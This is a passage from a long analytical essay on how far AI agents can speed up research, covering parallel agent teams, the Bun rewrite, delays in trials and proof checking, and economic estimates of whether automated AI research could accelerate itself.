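A single agent can also struggle to run several experiments at once. When *ResearchGym* (2026) let research agents start several training runs in parallel, the agents spent their time fixing coordination problems and got worse results than when they ran them one at a time. In one case, the agent launched three jobs whose logs stayed empty, and it scored zero on every repetition.

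Better organization can recover some of the loss. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Teams that shared their findings and gave each agent a specialized role produced programs with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those produced by agents exploring independently. They also beat teams that shared findings without assigning roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%. When agents share everything, they may all settle on the same idea too early.

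The best evidence on speed comes from a model trained to work in groups. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had one agent act as chief executive and hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents communicated through message boards and all received the same reward for the group's result. A time limit during training made working in parallel worthwhile.

On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the full group of agents scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Much of the gain came from doing more work, since across the tests a single agent that could write as much text as the whole group recovered about four fifths of the group's advantage. The group's main benefit was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

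Nine agents that divided the work perfectly would have needed a ninth of the time. A threefold speedup from nine agents corresponds to λ = 0.5. This comparison is rough because groups didn't have to hire all eight specialists and, unlike research, the tests had known answers. The gains were largest in office-type work that the agents could split up, and there were none on the coding tests.

Training made a large difference. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of group, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 tests. During training, the Avalon groups learned to review one another's work more often and to appoint more team leaders in software projects. This is an improvement in parallelization technology, though the study tested groups of at most nine.

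Some companies already use far larger groups. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once to produce its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, groups of this size can do original mathematics. To estimate λ, though, researchers would also need to know how far 1,000 agents would have got in the same time.

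### The rewriting of Bun

Agents have shared work most successfully when the goal was already clear. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a full year to translate them (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Claude took 11 days, which is about 33 times as fast by his estimate.

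Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. But there is outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote down the rules for the other agents. He tested the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections.

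About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with one another's work. One set aside all the unsaved changes in their shared folder, another restored them, and a third command erased changes. The disk was too small for Sumner to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he banned the commands that caused the trouble and put 16 agents on each of four copies. A single slow search could still freeze the disk for all the agents for minutes.

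This job was unusually easy to divide. Each agent could see from the old program exactly what its file had to do, so the agents could translate many files without waiting for one another. Bun also had tests containing a million checks, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Researchers looking for a better battery have no finished battery to copy and no such tests to show immediately whether they have succeeded.

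Even so, much of the work had to happen in order. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at that point nothing worked. The agents had to untangle parts of the program that depended on each other, which revealed about 16,000 errors. After they fixed those, Bun crashed on startup. They could run the tests only after fixing the crash, and the number of failing test files then fell from 972 to 23 in two days. At each stage, 64 agents could divide up the known errors, but they had to fix those before they could find the next ones.

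## Research steps that have to wait for one another

Most research contains waits like those in the rewriting of Bun, and extra workers don't shorten them. What does shorten them depends on whether the researcher is waiting for a line of thought, a computation or something in the physical world, such as a growing cell or an official's decision. If the steps of a project follow one another,

calendar time = thinking time / s + computing time / c + n × L

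where s is how many times faster the thinking goes, c is how many times faster the computing goes, n is the number of rounds of physical experiments, and L is the length of one round.

Suppose a project needs four years of thinking, one year of computing and five experiments that each take a year. If thinking became 100 times as fast and computing 10 times as fast, the total would fall from ten years to a little over five. Even infinitely fast thinking and computing would still leave five years of experiments, unless someone found a way to run fewer or shorter ones.

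### How fast AI can think

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Running a thousand copies gives a thousand lines of reasoning, but none of them finishes sooner. To speed up each copy, developers can use faster chips or a smaller model. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

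Amodei based his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed on how fast AI handled text in 2024. It could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, 60 times as long as the AI. Typing that page at 40 words a minute takes about 38 times as long as the AI takes to write it, and a scientist who needs an hour to compose it takes 180 times as long. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which human activity the AI replaces.

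In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the AI produced over 500 times as many words per second as the debaters. That doesn't make it 500 times as fast at research, partly because current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many words as a person to reach the same conclusion, a 500-fold advantage in writing speed becomes a 50-fold advantage in thinking speed. An AI also has to wait for the programs it runs.

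Better AI won't necessarily run faster. Amodei noted that larger models tend to run more slowly but better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AIs doing research could focus on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. They would have to work much faster than Amodei assumes. At 100 times human speed, an AI would complete a forty-year career in about five months, so a thousand consecutive careers would take 400 years. Even if the AI worked around the clock and the person worked forty-hour weeks, those careers would take the AI about 95 years.

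A 50-fold speedup is already a lot for a single problem, though. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model developed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. At 50 times human speed, that equals about two years of full-time thought. The problem is nearly 90 years old, so the large number of agents working on it probably mattered too.

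### Computations that have to run in order

A computer that adds 1,024 numbers one after another needs 1,023 steps. If it has enough processors to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only ten rounds. The *serial depth* of a computation is the number of rounds it needs with unlimited processors. Running a neural network once consists mostly of multiplications and sums like these, so its serial depth is small.

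Training a network involves a much longer chain of dependent steps, because each update starts from the result of the last one. Suppose a training run takes three months and makes a million updates, or one every 7.8 seconds. More chips can share the work of each update, but exchanging their results takes time. To finish the run in a day, the chips would have to complete each update in less than a tenth of a second. The developer could instead use more data per update and make fewer updates, though beyond a certain amount the extra data barely improves each update.

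More efficient training methods can also shorten a run. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do the three-month run in one month after a year of progress, and in ten days after two years. If the developer uses the spared computation to train a better model instead, the run takes as long as before.

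Simulations can also require many steps that each depend on the one before. To simulate a molecule's movement, a computer typically moves its atoms forward by about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, and then recalculates the forces on them. Simulating a protein for a thousandth of a second takes a trillion such steps. At a million steps per second, that takes about 12 days, even if many other computers are free. Replacing an experiment with a simulation therefore doesn't always save time.

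### Waiting for the physical world and for institutions

Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. Amodei, a former biologist, writes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, or decades to measure long-term effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or high-tech factory also takes around one to three years, not counting permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

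In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

| Limiting factor | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Learning from cells what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more data from particle accelerators | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
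| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better measuring tools in biology, but very little in chaotic systems |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Better trial rules, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Some of these are limits rather than delays. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only three days. Even a cleverer forecaster can't fix this by waiting longer. But a shortage of data becomes a delay if someone can build an instrument to collect the data.

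Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back severely at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He also thinks they will limit the gains from using AI to build better AI, because a smarter system still has to wait for the same experiments.

A government can shorten delays that come from rules, but not delays that come from nature, such as the time it takes a mouse to age. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. The agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the wait.

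### A drug that AI discovers 100 times faster

The mRNA COVID vaccines are about the best case for a quick drug programme. Amodei gives nine months for their approval, and about a year from start to finish for a drug that moves at this pace. Suppose the other three months went on discovery and preparation. If AI did that part 100 times faster, it would take about a day, and the whole programme would take nine months instead of twelve, a speedup of only 1.33 times. Even this estimate is too high, since some of the three months would have gone on making doses and testing them in animals, which AI could not make 100 times faster.

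The table compares the vaccine with two slower programmes. Their durations are round numbers for illustration.

| Programme | Discovery | Trials and approval | Overall speedup if discovery goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID vaccine | 3 months | 9 months | 1.33 |
| Ordinary drug | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Drug that slows ageing | 5 years | 20 years | 1.25 |

To do better, the company has to shorten the trials. Suppose a trial needs 3,000 patients, each followed for two years, and 20 hospitals each enrol five patients a month. Enrolment takes 30 months, so the whole trial takes four and a half years. With 200 hospitals, enrolment takes three months and the trial takes 27 months, half as long. Adding more hospitals can't bring it below 24 months, because watching 24 patients for a month each doesn't show who will be alive in two years.

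Researchers can finish a vaccine trial sooner by enrolling more people, because they are waiting for a certain number of participants to fall ill. Suppose one unvaccinated person in a thousand catches the disease each month, and the researchers need 150 cases among the unvaccinated. They would wait ten months with 15,000 unvaccinated participants, but only one month with 150,000. Enrolling more people doesn't shorten the wait for side effects that take a year to appear.

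If AI finds more effective drugs, it also speeds up their trials, because they need fewer patients. The number of patients a standard trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(effect size)², so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei thinks much of the delay in trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life and have serious side effects. Regulators also approve drugs with large effects more easily.

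He argues that regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. Shortening the trials that much would by itself make the programme 2.4 times as fast, a much bigger gain than faster discovery alone would bring. If discovery were also 100 times as fast, the programme would take just over two months instead of twelve, which is almost six times as fast.

Amodei's forecast for medicine allows about a year per drug and "a few tries", which fits easily into five to ten years. The weak assumption is that each drug takes only a year. COVID vaccines could be tested quickly because the virus's rapid spread produced many cases in a short time, and because a vaccine's effect on infections shows within months. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might take many years to show any benefit. If a trial takes eight years, only one fits in a decade, and researchers learn from a failure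 too late to complete a second.

Companies could test a hundred such drugs at once and have all the results after eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly that, for technology in general, a fixed lag of a few years would delay the decade of fast progress they describe but not prevent it. Testing in parallel works for drugs that don't depend on one another, but if each generation of drugs has to build on the trial results of the last, each one faces the lag again.

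### Mathematics and its 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians don't have to grow cells or follow patients, so AI should speed up mathematics more than almost any other science. In a large-scale test of this in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average published result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. One manuscript contains a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

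*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, if OpenAI's claims hold up, and another 27% as solved in special cases. It very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000.

Much of this is still unverified. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions state the same problems as the originals. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

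OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. AI can produce all three papers in an afternoon, but it is risky to start on the other two before someone has checked the first.

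Checking results has become the slow step. According to International Business Times Australia, experts typically need months or years to review a major result. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to put the proof into Lean and verify it. If expert review then takes six months, doing the AI's part 100 times faster would make the reviewed result available only about 2% sooner.

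A Lean check can also miss differences between the code and the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof with the paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The company also claims to have proved part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced that it is correct. At ten pages a day, reading the proof once would take about 115 days.

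AI could take over much of this work too. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which a model wrote a Lean proof for each of the ten results. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. Software can check a Lean proof, so people only have to check that the statement and its definitions are the right ones, and these are usually far shorter than the proof. For such results, review could take days instead of months.

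DeMillo, Lipton and a colleague argued almost fifty years ago that people come to accept a theorem by reading it, criticizing it, generalizing it and using it in their own work. All of this takes human attention, which is limited, so in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) DeMillo and Lipton expect hundreds of unreadable proofs to make the good ones harder to find. Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it.

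Their objection matters less if the next reader is also an AI. A computer can use a theorem in a new Lean proof without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. An AI that understood the older results could also choose the next problems. But if mathematics is meant to add to what people know, or if engineers have to trust a result before they use it, a person still has to read the result at human speed.

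### How much waiting there is in each field

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, guesses how much of the work in different fields AI could speed up. His guess for pure mathematics is perhaps 90%, which by Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speedup. For commercial aviation it is perhaps 30%, which allows a speedup of about 1.4 times. Aviation companies would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace their fleets. He offers these figures for the sake of argument and has not measured them, but they give a sense of how much the speedup might vary between fields.

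| Field | What researchers wait for | Length of one wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking of proofs | Hours by computer, months or years by experts |
| Software | Tests, then reactions from users | Seconds to hours for tests, often weeks for users |
| Biology | Cells, animals and patients | Days or weeks, months, and years respectively |
| Materials | Making samples and wearing them out | Days to years |
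| Energy | Building plants | One to three years, plus permits |

Software comes closest to mathematics. Programmers can run many tests in seconds, which is a large part of why Sumner's agents could rewrite Bun in 11 days. But tests don't show whether people want a new program.

In materials research, the wait depends on how long the material has to last. A home battery that charges and discharges once a day for ten years goes through 3,650 cycles. If each cycle takes four hours in the laboratory, the test takes about 20 months, and testing a thousand designs side by side takes just as long. Engineers can heat the cells or charge them harder to wear them out sooner. They then have to know that heated cells fail for the same reasons as cells in normal use, and the surest way to find out is to run some cells at normal temperature for years.

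Energy is probably the slowest of these fields when the invention is a new kind of power plant. If each plant takes two years to build and engineers need five successive versions to get the design right, construction alone takes ten years. A rich company could build five designs at once, but its engineers couldn't use the lessons from one to improve the next. Solar cells are quicker to develop, because a laboratory can make and measure a small one without building a power station.

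The differences within a field can be just as large, and an average for the whole field doesn't show them. In biology, a researcher who predicts how proteins bind may spend most of the day at a computer, while one who studies ageing may wait years for a single result.

### Replacing slow experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers can often avoid the wait, and AlphaFold is the best example. Duraisamy notes that working out the shape of one protein by experiment used to take an entire PhD. AlphaFold predicts a shape in seconds, and has predicted more than 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that at current rates, laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year.

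AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict a protein's final shape directly, without simulating the folding, which could take trillions of steps. It therefore removed both a slow experiment and a slow computation.

However, researchers had already done many of the slow experiments. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took 100,000 PhD years to collect. He adds that AI weather forecasts rely on more than fifty years of work on simulators and on combining them with measurements. AI could replace the experiments in these fields because it had thousands of examples with known answers and the new questions were much like the old ones.

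MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AlphaFold mostly predicts a protein's final shape, while experiments can also show how molecules attach to the protein and other properties that matter for drugs. A company that uses AlphaFold to save years of laboratory work still has to test its drug on people.

They expect simulations to replace physical experiments in several other fields, including synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and the study of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs. In the ten-year project at the start of this section, a simulator that made three of the five experiments unnecessary would cut the total from just over five years to just over two. Making the remaining two experiments half as long would cut it to just over one year.

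Better-chosen experiments save time in the same way. Suppose a disease has a thousand possible causes and only one is real. If each round of experiments rules out half of the remaining causes, researchers need ten rounds. If AI designs rounds that rule out nine tenths, they need three. If they can test all thousand causes at once, they need one. Amodei expects AI to learn more from the first round so that the second can focus on the key questions. But he thinks some rounds will always be necessary, because nobody can deduce certain things about the world without looking.

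A shortcut would save the most time in research on ageing, but it is also hardest to check there. Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test, that shows within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. Researchers could quickly test a candidate marker on blood samples stored decades ago from people whose later health they know. That would show whether the marker predicts how long untreated people live. But a new drug might improve the marker without lengthening anyone's life, and researchers could rule that out only by giving people the drug and waiting to see whether they live longer.

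## Whether faster AI research keeps making itself faster

When AI helps researchers find a better way to train AI, the next AI is better at research and can find the next improvement sooner. This doesn't happen when AI helps engineers build a better battery, because the AI stays the same. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

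People now use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for different things. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a period in which AI fits years of AI progress into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. They use *self-sustaining acceleration* for the more modest case in which AI progress keeps getting faster without additional people or chips.

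Most of the analysis holds the number of chips fixed, because better software can speed up further research much sooner than better chips can. A company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while better chips need factories that take years to build.

### Why the loop speeds up or fades

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. If better software makes the AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in step with the level of software, A, and the research equation becomes

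growth of AI software = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ − β)

The λ term comes from the larger workforce and the β term from rising difficulty. If r = λ/β is above 1, growth gets faster as the software improves. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the extra researchers can offset, and growth slows. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes six months and λ is 0.75.

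| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 4 years | 54 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 4.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.9 | 4.7 months | 2.2 months | 3 weeks |

Automating AI research could speed it up even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Research would jump to a faster pace when the AI researchers started work, provided the company could use them all at once, but Trammell's ceiling on parallel research might prevent that. The value of r determines whether the pace then keeps rising or falls back.

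### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures of 1.25% and 4% give an r of about 0.3, so a feedback loop that worked like ordinary research would fade quickly.

AI software has improved much faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use figures that amount to efficiency tripling each year while research staff grows about 2.3-fold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rates, 1.1 by 0.85, gives an r of about 1.3. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill, using other data, find central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Karthik Tadepalli lists two of these alongside other published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

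| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also give language models the most weight in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because an AI that can automate research will probably be built from a language model. They conclude that the loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

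Eth and Davidson's result depends on how fast efficiency has grown. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months, while the number of words a customer gets per dollar has doubled about every 3.6 months. With staff growing 2.3-fold a year, the first figure gives an r of about 1.2 and the second about 2.7. The second estimate is too high because it includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, a compromise between the two rates rather than a separate measurement.

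Efficiency figures also miss some progress. They are based on computing power, so they can't measure how much more useful a program became when developers turned it from one that continued internet text into an assistant that answers questions. Eth and Davidson think such new abilities may matter more than efficiency. But they also cite a survey of computer algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the types had barely improved in decades. If researchers move from language models to a very different kind of AI, the fast improvement of recent years may not carry over.

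### The frictions

Chan and colleagues describe four obstacles that could stop AI research from continuing to speed itself up, and conclude that explosive progress is possible but uncertain. Their article has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

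AI also needs experimental compute and data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have dealt with this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs faster. It works badly in biology, where feedback comes from slow experiments. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. If so, automating AI research means automating the production of good data, which may be harder than tuning programs.

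Tasks that AI can't do also slow AI research. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

The last friction is training time, which can be three months or more for a leading model. If every new model had to be trained from scratch, the loop could repeat at most four times a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research gets fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration. But a company could avoid starting from scratch by training an existing model further, or use better algorithms to shorten its training runs.

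### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

An AI researcher with a new idea for training models has to test it by training one. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers have no more computing power for experiments to share than a thousand people had. They can choose their tests more carefully, but whether that is enough to keep research speeding up depends on how well thinking can replace computing power.

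*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for the feedback loop in AI research to accelerate at each elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor.

| Elasticity between thinking and experimental compute | What the loop needs in order to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × thinking's share of research input above 1 |
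| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find |

The last row requires ideas to get easier to find, which is implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves. The middle row's condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put the share of experimental compute at about two thirds, which leaves one third for thinking, so r would have to be above 3. Their estimates of r are 1.2 to 1.9, and multiplying them by one third gives 0.4 to 0.6, below the required 1.

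Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power, and an r above 1 would be enough for the loop to keep speeding itself up.

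But Whitfill and Wu get the opposite answer from the same data when they count experiments instead of computing power, and require each experiment to be close in size to the company's largest model. The largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose relative to researchers' pay, even as each calculation got cheaper. With this measure, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

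The two answers differ because nobody knows whether small experiments show what works in large models. Suppose a company sets aside as much computing power for experiments as it uses to train its largest model. It can run only one full-size experiment, but it can run a thousand if models a thousandth of the size give reliable answers.

Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips could run more and more of them. That helps if the experiments can stay the same size. However, better algorithms also let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. If a useful experiment always needs a fixed fraction of the computing power of the largest training run, the number of experiments the company can run never changes.

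Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Researchers may learn little about very large models from small experiments, but they already make some predictions from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so.

History gives the pessimists some support. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular inventions. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model. The other changes contributed only about 2.6-fold over those eleven years. If developers had never built larger models, most of the gain might not have appeared. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected to have the chips for them. With a fixed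 number of chips, they might have looked for and found different ideas.

Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the matter. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would do no harm, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. The favourable estimate also depends on how computing costs are calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level at which the loop can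 accelerate.

A shortage of experimental compute could also end the acceleration only after research has become far faster than it is today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve about 30 times as fast as now.

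AI companies could find out more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running this experiment with AI agents instead of human teams to save money. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### AI has to get cheaper as well as more capable

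The standard equation also treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His October 2026 paper therefore separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. The loop accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r.

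For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 (both in logarithms), and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he gets 3.45.

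Capability therefore seems to be improving easily fast enough, while efficiency is on the borderline. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both capability and efficiency improved fast enough in 49% of them, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and much of that evidence is poor.

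The speed of efficiency gains matters more than all the other inputs together. The loop never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it accelerated in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this speed range from about 9% a year, counting only Gundlach's 2.6-fold gain, to more than threefold a year, based on what companies charge to run freely available models.

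Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it could be too optimistic. The capability figure also depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. If Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tests, 3.45 is too high. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as merely more efficient and assumes AI never takes over the last human task.

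### How much each better model has to add

The loop can start to accelerate before AI does all the research, if each better model speeds up research by enough. To work out how much is enough, Cunningham and colleagues measure models with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

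The index rises by 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold (the base of natural logarithms), so a doubling of efficiency raises it by about 4.5 points. They take the return to research, r, to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With r at 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. A 4.5-point rise in the index must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

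Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this measure, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain since early 2025 has been around 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

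The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but the index score they use is for a different model, Opus 4.8. A twofold gain, the top of the range for the value of work in METR's survey, would mean only about 4% per point.

However, the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% gain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates as high as tenfold. With a tenfold gain and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note on METR's website, though METR says the note may not reflect its own views. The two do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

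The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the gain from the newest models is probably larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests a stronger feedback loop, but it also means research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithms don't improve proportionally faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

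### Acceleration in a few abilities

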